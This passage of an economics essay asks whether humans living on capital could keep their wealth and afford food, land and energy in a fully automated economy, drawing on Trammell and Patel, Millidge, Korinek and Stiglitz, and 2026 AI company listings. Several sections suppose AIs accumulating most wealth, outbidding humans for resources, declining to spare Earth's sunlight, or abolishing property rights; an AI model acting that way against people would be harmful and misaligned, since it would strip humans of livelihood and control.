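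An investor can sensibly aim for something other than fast growth. A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that Kelly investors dominate in most possible worlds but don't have the highest average wealth across all of them. The all-in investor above has a higher average because she becomes extremely rich in a few very lucky worlds. *Growth Optimal Investment and Pricing of Derivatives* adds that the Kelly rule is best only for someone with logarithmic utility, and that economic horizons are often too short for its long-run advantage to show.

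Most retirees would rather be safe than dominate, but accepting slower growth for safety reduces their relative wealth as much as extra spending would. If their wealth grows 2 percentage points a year more slowly than that of investors who reinvest everything, the ratio of their wealth to those investors' wealth falls to about 14 percent of its starting value in a century, even if they spend nothing.

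### When capital no longer needs workers

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a fully automated future.

In the past, production needed both capital and labour. A third hammer is little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. Trammell and Patel compared this to a desert in which a few people own all the oases. If every owner digs more wells, the price of water may fall so far that the owners earn less in total than before. They cited a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labour.

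Two invented economies each start with one worker, one machine and an output of 4 units, split equally between the worker and the machine's owner. In one, machines and workers are complements, and K machines produce 8K/(K + 1). In the other, they are substitutes, and K machines produce (√K + 1)². The second formula is a simple case of one that Trammell used in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*.

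| Machines per worker | Complements: income per machine | Complements: wage | Complements: owners' share | Substitutes: income per machine | Substitutes: wage | Substitutes: owners' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.0008 | 7.8 | 1% | 1.1 | 11 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 0.00000008 | 8.0 | 0.01% | 1.01 | 101 | 99% |

If machines and labour are complements, the owners of a hundred machines earn less in total than the owner of one machine did. If they are substitutes, income per machine never falls below 1, so accumulation can continue and owners receive nearly all income, though the worker's wage also rises from 2 to 101. Trammell used formulas like these to show that labour's share of income can shrink towards zero while wages rise. Wages can still fall if natural resources run short, as in Barnett's formula.

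Once inequality stops correcting itself, Trammell and Patel expect it to stabilise only if everyone faces the same tax rate, suffers no shocks to their wealth, saves at the same rate and earns the same return. Even then, it might settle at an income Gini coefficient of about 0.95, on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person receives everything. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect both saving rates and returns to differ between people. The model at the start of this section shows that unequal saving rates alone would keep inequality from stabilising.

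Someone who squanders an inheritance today can go back to work, and young people without property can save from their wages. Trammell and Patel think that under full automation, a family that squandered its wealth could essentially never catch up. They therefore expect owners to put more wealth into trusts that stop heirs from spending it quickly.

Trammell and Patel also expect charitable foundations that spend slowly to gain a larger share of wealth. American law generally requires foundations to spend at least 5 percent of their assets a year, which Trammell and Patel consider nearly meaningless if interest rates are many times higher. That is true of a foundation's absolute growth, but if a foundation paid out 5 percent a year, its wealth relative to that of an investor who reinvested everything would fall to 0.7 percent of its starting level in a century. The rule would therefore matter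 a great deal to anyone concerned about shares of wealth, unless foundations found ways around it, as Trammell and Patel think they largely can.

### Would returns stay high enough?

Brian Albrecht, the economist who wrote the Economic Forces reply, accepted that capital's share of income could rise a long way but doubted that it would reach 100 percent. For that to happen, either machines must replace workers perfectly in every task, or capital must keep growing faster than labour forever. Such endless growth requires a new machine to earn more than depreciation plus the return savers demand for waiting, however many machines already exist.

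Albrecht argued that fast progress makes this condition harder to meet, because each new generation of machines makes the last one obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want a 3 percent return, a machine must earn at least 33 percent a year. For a net return of 30 percent, as in the examples above, it would have to earn 60 percent. He thought it just as possible that capital's share of income would rise to 60 or 70 percent and then stop.

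Albrecht's condition is correct, but he did not show that an automated economy would fail to meet it. Robots that build robots might produce far more than a third of their own value each year. *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation* (Bond and Kremens, 2024) likewise derives a condition that determines whether all income goes to capital, so automating every task would not guarantee that outcome. The dispute is about how productive machines will be in a fully automated economy, which nobody has yet measured.

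Albrecht's middle scenario could be harder than the extreme one for people who live on property. Accumulation would stop when the net return fell to the rate savers demand, which he put at 3 to 5 percent. The couple would then need $1 million to $1.7 million to support their $50,000 a year, and Ramsey's logic would apply again. Unlike workers, beings that could not work would have no wages to live on. The couple would be safe if they had already grown rich while returns were high.

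Trammell has since questioned his own premise in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, which notes that some goods are "human-intrinsic", since part of what people want from a concert is that humans perform it. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, made a similar argument in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He pointed out that the share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 81 percent in 1810 to about 1 percent two centuries later, while new and better-paid kinds of work appeared. He expects people to keep wanting art, company and podcasts from other people. This demand would help humans who are willing to work, but it would do less for software minds or for anyone who wants to spend their days at leisure.

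### Does a falling share matter?

Thompson also asked whether it matters who owns the robots if everyone's material desires are met. He thinks people judge their lives by comparison with others, so they could feel poor even with plenty. One commenter on Trammell's post about wages guessed that, for most people, much longer lives and a huge supply of amazing goods would outweigh any jealousy. In any case, envy seems a weak reason to worry about survival, since the couple could resent their neighbours for owning galaxies and still have plenty to eat.

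In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi says he would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. He agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but thinks it also relies on several unstated premises that are unlikely to hold, such as that humans remain the main owners of capital. If AIs could own property, he argues, they would earn the best returns and end up with all of it. This would make them the full reinvestors in the model above. The couple could still live well, since their survival depends on C and r, not on who owns the rest.

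A falling share does matter for goods in fixed supply, such as Hanson's property with a sea view. If the price of such property rises in line with the wealth of full reinvestors, the woman who spends 3 percent a year can afford only a twentieth as much of it after a century as she could at the start, even though she is 500 billion times richer.

Power is a more serious concern, because influence over laws and officials probably depends more on relative wealth than absolute wealth. Zvi accepted that people are often right to fear inequality for this reason. Trammell and Patel want to spread ownership of capital partly to keep what they call "real power" widely shared.

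A commenter on Zvi's post went further and argued that runaway inequality destroys the social compact that makes property rights enforceable. If so, the perfect property rights assumed at the start of this section could not survive the inequality that the same model produces. The couple might then face threats both from people who own nothing and from reinvestors trillions of times richer, since neither group would have much reason to respect the couple's million dollars.

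## Can a passive investor own a share of industries that do not yet exist?

The wealth of two people who save at the same rate and take the same risks can still diverge if one owns the new companies and the other owns only the old ones. A passive investor who buys a share of the whole market and leaves it alone owns part of every company listed today, but no part of a company founded next year.

Suppose all companies together are worth $100 trillion, and the retired couple's fund holds $1 million of that, spread in proportion to each company's value. A new robotics company then grows until it is worth $20 trillion. If half of its value comes from customers it took from older firms, those firms are now worth $90 trillion. The couple's fund falls to $900,000, and their share of all corporate wealth falls by 18 percent. If the new company took no customers from older firms, the couple would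 keep their $1 million, but their share would still fall by 17 percent. Their fund can buy into the company once it lists on a stock exchange, but only at the market price. The couple would then share in its later growth but not in its earlier growth, which went to the founders and their first backers.

Existing companies also dilute their owners by issuing new shares. If a company with 100 shares worth $1 each sells ten more at that price, the old shareholders' stake falls from 100 percent to 91 percent, but they lose no money because the company now has ten more dollars. If it sells the new shares for 50 cents each, every share ends up worth about 95 cents, and the old shareholders are poorer. Before it went public in 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, warned investors that issuing non-voting shares would dilute the economic interests of its ordinary shareholders, according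 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

### Millidge's argument

Millidge argued in his 2024 essay that humans could own all the capital at the start of an AI boom, lose none of it to theft, and still see their share of wealth shrink quickly.

He began with changes in what counts as capital. Capital was mostly farmland before industrialisation. Factories, canals and railways were new kinds of capital that paid better and were easier to multiply, so industrialists who started with little could overtake landowners. In an AI boom, the best assets might be computing power, AI systems or things nobody has thought of yet. People who own today's assets would have to sell them and buy into businesses they barely understand.

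The owner of an index fund doesn't need to pick winners, but Millidge replied that an index consists mainly of established firms, while most of the growth in a boom comes from a few new sectors. No fund can buy a piece of every start-up, even in Silicon Valley alone. The fastest-growing firms may also not need much outside money. Someone who buys one factory with a small loan and pays for the next out of profits never has to sell investors a large stake.

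Investors could still keep all the gains by charging each entrepreneur the most they would pay, but they would have to act as a monopoly and know each entrepreneur's prospects. Suppose a field earns £100 a year in farm rent, and a cotton mill on the same field would earn its builder £1,000 a year before rent. The landowner knows little about cotton, and the builder could rent from a neighbour instead. The landowner and builder might settle on a rent of £150, leaving the builder £850 a year to invest. Millidge expected independent AIs to build up their own capital in this way and reinvest it.

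This part of the argument depends on entrepreneurs being scarce. Millidge noted that founders get good terms when few people have their skills and many people have money to invest. Copyable digital minds could reverse that. If a million copies of a capable AI founder were competing for funds, investors might be able to offer each of them little more than its running costs. Founders would still keep some of the value, because they may know things that investors don't, but perhaps much less than founders in Silicon Valley keep today.

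Who gains from the couple's shrinking share depends on who owns the AI founders. Trammell and Patel note that new founders currently stop the largest old fortunes from taking all of the growth. They expect this to end once entrepreneurs are capital that people own and leave to their heirs. On that view, an AI founder's earnings go to its human owner, and wealth shifts from poorer investors to richer ones. Millidge assumed that AIs hold their own money, so in his version wealth shifts from humans to AIs.

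### How fast a small leak compounds

If newcomers take a fraction λ of all wealth in each round, the original owners' share after n rounds is

$$(1-\lambda)^n$$

If 1 percent leaks away each round, 37 percent is left after 100 rounds and less than 1 percent after 500. Millidge thought the real leak was far larger and guessed that established owners today capture less than half of the value.

He described the rounds as economic generations, which pass more quickly when growth is faster, but he did not say how long they last. If a round is a year, the owners keep 37 percent after a century. If it is the time the economy takes to double, 100 rounds would take 1,500 years at today's pace, or a little over eight years at the monthly doublings that Hanson expected for ems. But 100 doublings would make the economy about 10³⁰ times as large, so anyone who still owned 37 percent would be far richer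 than at the start. Physical limits would probably stop growth long before the economy became that large.

The formula is also harsher than the story behind it, because it lets newcomers take 1 percent of everything, including what the owners already had. In Millidge's story, newcomers mostly keep part of the wealth that they help to create. Suppose instead that the economy doubles in each round, and that existing owners capture a fraction c of the increase. Each doubling then multiplies the original owners' share by (1 + c)/2 and their wealth by 1 + c. Ten doublings, with no spending, give these results:

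| Part of new wealth that existing owners capture | Original owners' share after ten doublings | Their wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1,024 times |
| 99% | 95% | 974 times |
| 90% | 60% | 613 times |
| 50% | 5.6% | 58 times |
| 0% | 0.1% | unchanged |

A leak as large as Millidge's guess would destroy the owners' relative position within ten doublings but still leave them 58 times richer. They would become poorer in absolute terms only if newcomers also took value that the owners already had, as the robotics company did when it won customers from older firms. Millidge accepted that humans with capital would probably see high returns during the boom. His argument is about power, and it gives the couple little reason to fear hunger unless their living costs also rise 58-fold.

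### The landed aristocrats

Like Barnett, Millidge used the landed aristocracy as his main historical example. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, but they declined within one or two centuries. Millidge took this as evidence that owning the old forms of capital does not guarantee owning the new ones.

The British record fits this pattern less well than he suggested. In *Men of Property* (1981), the historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners made up more than half of Britain's richest people until about 1880, a century after the first cotton mills. Many had gained from industry without understanding it, because the coal lay under their land and the cities spread over it. The Duke of Bridgewater built a canal to carry coal from his own mines to Manchester. The Grosvenor family, still among the richest in Britain, owned fields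 west of London that became Mayfair and Belgravia.

The steep decline came later. David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990) describes how cheap grain from overseas undercut British farming from the late 1870s. Rents fell by about a quarter in two decades. Railways and steamships had brought the American prairies into competition with English fields, so here a new industry did reduce the absolute wealth of people who owned only the old kind of capital. Unlike owners of index funds, who can sell on any trading day, many of these landowners had also been unable to diversify, because family settlements often kept an heir from selling the estate freely until Parliament changed the law in 1882.

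Rich families in general lost their advantage slowly. Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins (2015), in *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility in England*, followed 18,869 people with rare surnames who died between 1858 and 2012. They found a link between the wealth of relatives as far as five generations apart, and estimated that 70 to 75 percent of a family's advantage, measured on a logarithmic scale, passed to each new generation. At 70 percent, a family ten times as rich as average would have children five times as rich as average, and after five generations its descendants would be about one and a half times as rich. Division among heirs, spending and taxes all contributed to this decline, so it isn't a clean measure of leakage.

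The example therefore supports Millidge on relative wealth, though over a longer period than he implied and for more reasons than he gave. It is weaker evidence about survival because, as he acknowledged, many descendants of aristocrats live better than their ancestors did.

### Two percent a year

William Bernstein and Robert Arnott (2003), in *Earnings Growth*, estimated how much new firms and new shares take from existing investors. They compared the growth of national economies in the twentieth century with that of dividends and share prices, and found that dividends and prices grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly. They attributed the gap to new enterprises, which add to national output but not to the earnings of existing companies.

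Bernstein and Arnott checked this by comparing the total value of the US stock market since the 1920s with an index of share prices. The total rises when companies issue shares or new firms list, while the index tracks only the price of existing shares. The total grew about 2 percent a year faster than the index, even after subtracting share buybacks.

A gap of that size would shrink an owner's share about sevenfold in a century, but only if she spent every dividend. According to *Triumph of the Optimists* (2002), by Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton, US shares returned between 6 and 7 percent a year after inflation in the twentieth century, with dividends reinvested. The US economy grew by a little over 3 percent a year. Before taxes and fees, an American investor could therefore have spent about 3 percent of her holdings every year and kept pace with the economy, despite dilution.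 US shareholders were unusually lucky, so this is closer to a best case than a typical one.

The dilution also varies from year to year, and it may be worst when technology moves fastest. *Displacement Risk and Asset Returns* (Nicolae Gârleanu, Leonid Kogan and Stavros Panageas, 2012) models an economy in which innovation reduces the profits of existing firms and makes older workers' skills less valuable. Investors would like to insure themselves by buying a claim on future innovators' profits, but many of those innovators have not been born and so cannot sign a contract. The economy can therefore grow quickly while existing shareholders get little of the growth. The paper also compares consumption across birth cohorts in household surveys and finds support for the model.

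In their model, growth companies, whose value lies mainly in future products, lose less from a burst of innovation than established firms do, so owning them is a partial hedge. Investors pay extra for that protection and so accept lower average returns. The couple could tilt their fund towards such companies, but they would have less to live on in ordinary years.

Kogan, Dimitris Papanikolaou and Noah Stoffman (2020), in *Left Behind*, found that even investors who own the innovating firms miss part of the gain. In their model, which they fitted to real market data, that part goes to human inventors, who cannot sell claims on ideas they have not yet had. This is close to Millidge's point about founders. It may not carry over to full automation, though, because a company that owned an AI inventor could sell shares in it.

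### Who could buy the AI companies

An index fund cannot buy a firm that stays private. Trammell and Patel calculated from Federal Reserve data that private firms' share of US nonfinancial corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent by the time they wrote. That share overstates how much fast growth ordinary investors miss, because it includes slow-growing family businesses as well as AI start-ups. But suppose the private 19 percent grew by 10 percent a year and the public 81 percent by 5 percent. After 30 years, a fund that held only public companies would have more than quadrupled in value, but those companies' share of the total would have fallen to 51 percent.

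They blame this trend mainly on intangible assets. Outsiders can count a company's machines, but they can't easily judge an unpublished technology, and publishing the details might destroy its value. Unlike large investors, small ones can't pay experts to examine the technology privately, so they offer less for the shares, and the company has less reason to list.

Their December 2025 essay used xAI as an example of a company that ordinary savers could not own directly. Savers could buy a stake within six months, because SpaceX, which had combined with xAI, went public in June 2026. Randall (2026), in *Anthropic IPO opens retail access to AI at scale*, reported that individuals asked for more than $100 billion of SpaceX shares. The company had set aside 30 percent of the offering for them, enough to meet about a quarter of that demand.

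Anthropic followed on November 19, raising $81.3 billion from the public, which CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) described as a record. Randall wrote that the company planned to reserve 15 to 20 percent of the shares on offer for individuals. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026) gives the valuation as $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, the offering was about 5.4 percent of the company, and the part reserved for individuals was roughly 1 percent.

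Much of the growth had already happened by then. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that its ordinary shares had never traded publicly before. Investors who were allocated shares the day before trading began paid $83 a share, while anyone who bought at the opening paid $111.50, or 34 percent more (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

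Index funds buy in later still, and at different times. Vanguard's *Anthropic’s IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026) notes that some indexes admit new listings within five trading days. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 on December 21, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). But Terzo (2026), in *He Wants Anthropic in His S&P 500 401(k)*, warned that one rule could keep it out of S&P 500 funds for at least a year. Funds that buy early may overpay. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compared index funds to force-fed geese because they have to buy at any price. If a new company turns out to be overvalued, the early owners who sold will have gained at the expense of people like the couple. Constantin cited a research firm that thought Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion.

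Most indexes also count only the shares that the public can trade. If the couple's fund holds a millionth of the tradable shares of every listed company, it directly holds about a millionth of 5.4 percent of Anthropic. But the fund also owns shares in Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose projected stakes in Anthropic EconoTimes put at 14.7 and 13.7 percent, or 28.4 percent combined. The couple therefore own about five times as much of Anthropic through those two companies as they do directly. Altogether they have roughly a third of what they would have if their fund held a millionth of everything. That gap is large, but much smaller than the 5.4 percent suggests. Millidge's picture of an index full of incumbents leaves out the incumbents' stakes in new companies.

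OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, remained private. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Chen, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't file for IPO this year*). EconoTimes reported on December 1 that the company was seeking up to $20 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (*OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). Most savers could own part of it only through public companies with a stake, such as Microsoft.

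### Could AI advisers open private markets?

Venture capitalists already invest in start-ups for other people, and AI advisers might do the same for everyone at little cost. Trammell and Patel agree that AI could make intangible assets easier to price and small savings easier to pool. If the couple's adviser were as capable as any AI founder and worked faithfully for them, much of the information gap that Millidge describes would close.

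Even with good advice, households face a legal barrier. American law generally reserves private offerings for "accredited" investors, such as people who earn more than $200,000 a year or own more than $1 million besides their home. The couple, with exactly $1 million, would narrowly fail to qualify. Advisers also can't assess technology they never see, and a company with a valuable secret won't show it to the advisers of ten million households. It might show it to one fund that invests for all ten million, as companies already do with large pension funds. So pooling looks more promising than advice, if the law allows it and the fees stay low. Trammell and Patel see extreme inequality as a further obstacle. Companies accept the costs of listing to reach more money, and they would have little reason to list if a few people held nearly all of it.

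Legal barriers would shut out most AIs as well as most people, so they do not by themselves move wealth from humans to machines. They favour those who already have access, currently founders, employees and large investors. AIs would benefit if companies began paying them in shares.

Many households own few shares of any kind, which is a more basic problem than missing the next Anthropic. Trammell and Patel report that the wealthiest 1 percent of Americans hold 54 percent of the public stock that households own, and the poorer half hold 1 percent. The poorer half have about half of their wealth in real estate, usually their own homes. An ordinary house plays no part in making chips, robots or energy, so its owners could end up in the bottom row of the table above, with the same wealth in an economy a thousand times larger. They would still have somewhere to live, but the house would pay no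 dividends they could spend on food.

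## Could growing wealth still fail to buy food, land and energy?

An owner whose wealth grows every year can still go hungry if the price of food grows faster. Suppose the retired couple have an income of $50,000 a year and spend $5,000 of it on food. Their income grows by 3 percent a year and the economy by 5 percent. After a century their income is about $960,000. If machines can produce ever more food at a constant cost, the couple still pay $5,000 a year, now a tiny share of their income. But if food depends on something nobody can make more of, such as farmland, and food prices rise as fast as the economy, their groceries cost about $660,000 a year. Twenty years later groceries take their whole income, even though that income would buy more than thirty times as many manufactured goods as it did at the start.

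In the first case, only absolute wealth matters, so a tiny share of a huge economy is ample. In the second, how much food the couple can buy depends on their wealth relative to everyone else's. The second case is far from today's conditions, because most of the price of food pays for labour, machinery and transport, which automation should make cheaper. Food would probably become cheaper for a while before the cost of land made it expensive.

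### When a fixed supply makes something expensive

A thing can be fixed in supply and still be cheap, as long as nobody wants much more of it. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, modelled an economy in which people use a basic resource either directly or as an input for automated goods, and also compete for a fixed good such as land. The total rent on the fixed good is

$$R = \frac{\beta}{\gamma}(M - E)$$

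Here M is the stock of the basic resource, E is the part that goes into automated goods, and β and γ measure how much people value the fixed good and the basic resource.

Suppose people value the two equally, M is 100 and E is 40, so the rent on land is 60. If machines improve and people soon have all the automated goods they want, E might drop to 10, and the rent would rise to 90. But if people consume so many more of the cheaper goods that E rises to 70, the rent falls to 30. Better automation therefore does not always make land more expensive.

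In Song's model, however, automated goods need no land, while real factories, solar panels and data centres do. Growing demand for their output could therefore raise rents, although it lowers them in the model. The model probably fits human shoppers better than it fits competitors that turn everything they buy into more copies of themselves.

### The sunlight that feeds everyone

Nearly all food depends on sunlight. A human body runs on about 100 watts, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky noted in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). That is about 2,065 kilocalories a day, and 8.3 billion people need 0.83 terawatts. Earth intercepts about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, roughly one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. If crops turned 1 percent of this sunlight into food, they would supply 1,740 terawatts, and humanity would need about 0.05 percent of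 that.

Now suppose that competitors want all of this sunlight and spend everything they have on it. Humans then get the same share of sunlight as they have of wealth, and they starve once that share falls below what they need. If they start with half of all wealth, need a share f, and lose a fraction d a year relative to competitors, the number of years they have is

$$t = \frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{1-f}{f}$$

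If f is 0.05 percent and d is 3 percent, they have about 250 years. That value of d is the rate at which someone who spends 3 percent of her wealth each year falls behind those who reinvest everything.

The 1 percent figure for crops is optimistic. A good wheat field turns only about 0.2 percent of the light energy it receives into grain, and about half of the sunlight that reaches Earth gets to the ground. With those corrections, growing humanity's food takes about 0.5 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Factories that made food from solar electricity might use sunlight much more efficiently than plants, though.

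| Yearly loss relative to competitors | Years left if humans need 0.005% | Years left if humans need 0.05% | Years left if humans need 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | 760 | 530 |
| 3% | 330 | 250 | 180 |
| 10% | 99 | 76 | 53 |
| 30% | 33 | 25 | 18 |

If humans' relative loss is 3 percent a year, a tenfold error in the farming estimate moves the date by 77 years. The speed of relative decline matters far more. If human wealth doubled every two months while competitors' wealth doubled every month, as in the earlier example from Hanson's em economy, humans would reach the 0.05 percent level in 22 months.

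These figures also depend on humanity sharing its food equally. The poorer half of Americans hold 1 percent of household stocks. If the poorer half of humanity owned the same share of human wealth, they could no longer afford enough food after about 120 years, when humans as a group would still have 50 times the wealth they needed. Population growth would bring the date forward too. If the population grew by 1 percent a year, humans could afford enough food for only about 190 years, even if they shared it equally.

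The last stage would also go faster than the formula implies, because owners who spend most of their income on food have little left to reinvest and so fall behind more quickly.

### The resource share of income

Competitors spend only a small fraction of what they have on natural resources. Trammell and Patel put the resource share of world income at about 5 percent, citing *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024). That paper counts income from fossil fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture, and finds that the share stayed below 5 percent for half a century without a trend, and was about 3 percent in 2019. The share would be much higher if it included urban land, but people pay for urban land mostly to be near other people.

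A low resource share makes survival cheaper. If all natural resources together earn a fraction φ of world income, and humans need a fraction f of those resources, then the share of world income they must have is

$$f \times \varphi$$

With f at 0.05 percent and φ at 5 percent, humanity could feed itself on 0.0025 percent of world income. If its share of world income shrank by 3 percent a year, it would take about 350 years to fall to that level, a century longer than in the sunlight example. As φ rises towards 100 percent, the share of income that humans need rises towards the share of resources that they need, so the distinction between absolute and relative wealth gradually disappears.

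Trammell and Patel expect φ to stay low for a long time, but presume it would approach 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories filled the world. Eden and Kuruc thought a large rise was unlikely. Since 1970, the human population has doubled and the stock of machines and buildings has grown faster than the use of land, timber or water, yet the share of income going to resources has not risen. But Eden and Kuruc's forecast is for human populations close to those of the past, and trillions of copyable digital minds would be far outside that range.

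One version of their model shows how much this could matter:

$$\frac{\varphi}{1-\varphi} = c\left(\frac{N}{G}\right)^{\rho}$$

N is the supply of natural resources, G is the combined supply of labour and capital, c is a constant, and ρ measures how easily labour and capital can replace resources. If ρ is zero, φ never changes. If ρ is −0.25 and φ starts at 3 percent, φ reaches 15 percent after labour and capital have grown a thousandfold relative to resources, and 49 percent after they have grown a millionfold.

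These cases are hard to distinguish using historical data. With ρ at −0.25, a fourfold growth of labour and capital relative to resources would have raised φ only from 2.1 to 3 percent, and swings in the oil price could hide a rise that small. Half a century of flat data is therefore decent evidence about the next few doublings of the economy, but weak evidence about the twentieth doubling.

### Humans and machines in the same market

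In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), the economists Korinek and Stiglitz described how humans and AIs might compete for resources in what they called a Malthusian race. Humans turn food and housing into new humans at a rate that biology barely lets them improve. AIs turn energy, silicon and aluminium into new AIs, and the computing power that a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years.

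At first, the AIs mostly want things people have little use for, such as silicon, and humanity gains from the AIs' high productivity. As the AIs multiply, they start to bid for land and energy, and prices rise beyond what most people can pay. Korinek and Stiglitz thought the human population might shrink because people decided they could not afford the space and education they wanted for their children. They did not expect mass starvation.

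The economists were exploring what would happen if humans did not or could not own the AIs, and their result depends heavily on that assumption. If the couple's fund owned the companies that ran the machines, the couple would bid for land with part of the machines' earnings. They would then be priced out only if their share of those earnings grew more slowly than the price of land, which again depends on spending, dilution and control.

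*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds a second danger. As humans' share of spending shrinks, markets might stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on, making some necessities unavailable at almost any price. This seems less likely than high prices as long as billions of humans can still pay, because eight billion customers are as large a market for bread whether they make up all of the economy or a millionth of it. The danger would grow if only a few thousand people could still afford bread.

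Bostrom's picture of poor rentiers in *Superintelligence* assumes a world where this race is already over. Katja Grace doubted that picture in her reading guide, *Superintelligence 18*, but her reasons concern theft and population growth, and a rise in the price of necessities could make people poor without either. Still, she seems right while φ is near 5 percent, when a tiny share of world income would feed everyone. Bostrom's picture becomes plausible only when most income goes to resources and humans have a very small share of total income.

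Even then, his rentiers might not have to go without medicine and virtual reality, as he imagined. Kulveit and colleagues thought entertainment and drugs might be abundant while land and energy were scarce. That seems more likely for drugs than for entertainment, because making another dose of a known medicine takes few resources. Virtual worlds need energy to run, so they might become expensive along with food.

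### Owning the field

People who own the scarce resource themselves are in a much better position. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, the owners of land and other fixed resources eventually collect all the gains from growth. Song's model gives a formula for the share of a fixed good that each person can use:

$$u = (1-\delta)\mu + \delta\varepsilon$$

Here μ is the person's share of all other purchasing power, ε is their share of the fixed good, and δ is the weight people give that good in their spending. Suppose δ is one half and humans have lost practically all their other wealth but still own 1 percent of the land. They can use 0.5 percent of the land and rent out the rest to pay for other things. If they owned no land, they could use almost none.

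At current prices, this protection is cheap. Two people need about 600 square metres of good wheat land to grow their calories. Trammell and Patel note that pasture in Montana costs around $920 an acre. Even if it yielded only a tenth as much as good wheat land, the two would need only about an acre and a half, which would cost roughly $1,400. Growing enough calories for everyone on good wheat land would take about 0.5 percent of Earth's surface, roughly the area of Algeria.

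An owner who keeps such a field can ignore its price, at least until others vote for a land tax that she cannot pay. But she may be tempted to sell. Korinek and Stiglitz gave two reasons why people might sell to AIs. People may be less patient than AIs, and AIs may earn more from the same land and so offer more for it. A couple who sold their field for a thousand times what they paid would feel rich, but their descendants would have to buy food from whoever owned the land.

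Korinek and Stiglitz therefore suggested that humanity might need a legal limit on selling these resources to AIs, which would create a kind of human "reservation". Energy would need a different rule, because people use it up. They proposed permanent rights to a flow of energy, or an income that rises with resource prices. Both rules would have drawbacks. Owners who cannot sell cannot raise money in an emergency or move to a better asset, and the reservation would depend on the goodwill of whoever enforced the ban. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledged that all of this assumes very capable AIs do not abolish the property rights.

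### Room in space

Growth could reach Earth's limits quickly. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of energy, roughly 0.01 percent of the sunlight Earth receives. (Korinek and Stiglitz gave 0.1 percent, which looks about ten times too high.) After 13 doublings, energy use would about equal all of that sunlight. At today's pace of economic growth, 13 doublings take nearly 200 years, but at one doubling a month they take 13 months. If ems' energy use grew with their economy, supplying their cities could take up most of the planet within a year or two, although Hanson expected ems to leave most of it to humans once those cities had enough energy. More efficient hardware would delay that expansion.

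Heat might set a limit earlier. If fusion plants released 1,740 terawatts, about 90 times what humanity uses now, they would warm the planet roughly as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide. That would give industry a reason to leave Earth, but the people who stayed could suffer from the heat before industry left.

Korinek and Stiglitz noted that energy from beyond Earth could relieve the shortage. Once competitors can collect energy in space for less than they would pay a farmer for it, they have no reason to outbid farmers for land, and the price of farmland stops rising with their wealth. The eventual limit would then be the Sun's whole output. Under the other assumptions of the sunlight example, humans would need about one part in 4.6 trillion of that output to feed themselves. At a relative loss of 3 percent a year, they could keep buying enough food for about 970 years instead of 250.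 This assumes they can buy a share of the new supply, which depends on who may claim it.

Space would help only if it opened in time. Someone who cannot afford food may survive only a few weeks, so they cannot wait out ten years of high prices as an investor can. Earth also has factories and power grids already in place, which sunlight elsewhere does not replace, and it lets ems communicate with little delay. To an em running at a thousand times human speed, a message to the Moon would seem to take more than 20 minutes each way. Such ems might pay a great deal to stay close together on Earth. Their cities could be compact, though, so their demand would raise the price of city land much more than that of distant farmland.

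Yudkowsky objected to the idea that superintelligent AIs would leave Earth alone because the solar system is large. If they enclosed the Sun in a shell of solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would reduce their energy by only about 0.000000045 percent. He thought they still wouldn't leave the gap unless they cared about humans. He compared them to the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion but would not give away $77, about the same share of his wealth, for a purpose that meant nothing to him.

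The argument is convincing about gifts, but it applies less directly to owners who can pay. If all wealth were spent on sunlight at a uniform price, a billionth of the solar system's wealth would buy Earth's entire supply twice over. The low cost of leaving Earth its sunlight does not persuade an indifferent AI to give it away, but it does mean that humans with even a minute share of wealth could afford to buy it. The buyers would still need someone to enforce the purchase.

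They would also need a right to sunlight, which a deed to a field does not usually include. English law lets a building's owner stop a neighbour from blocking light that has come through a window for 20 years, but American courts have generally rejected that rule. Under the American approach, the couple could own their wheat field outright, pay every tax on it, and still have no claim against a company whose collectors blocked its sunlight.

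## Who controls wealth that AI agents manage for its owners?

If AI agents take over managing a couple's portfolio of shares, the couple may have to rely on those agents even to find out what they own. They can't inspect shares by walking outside, as they could with a wheat field.

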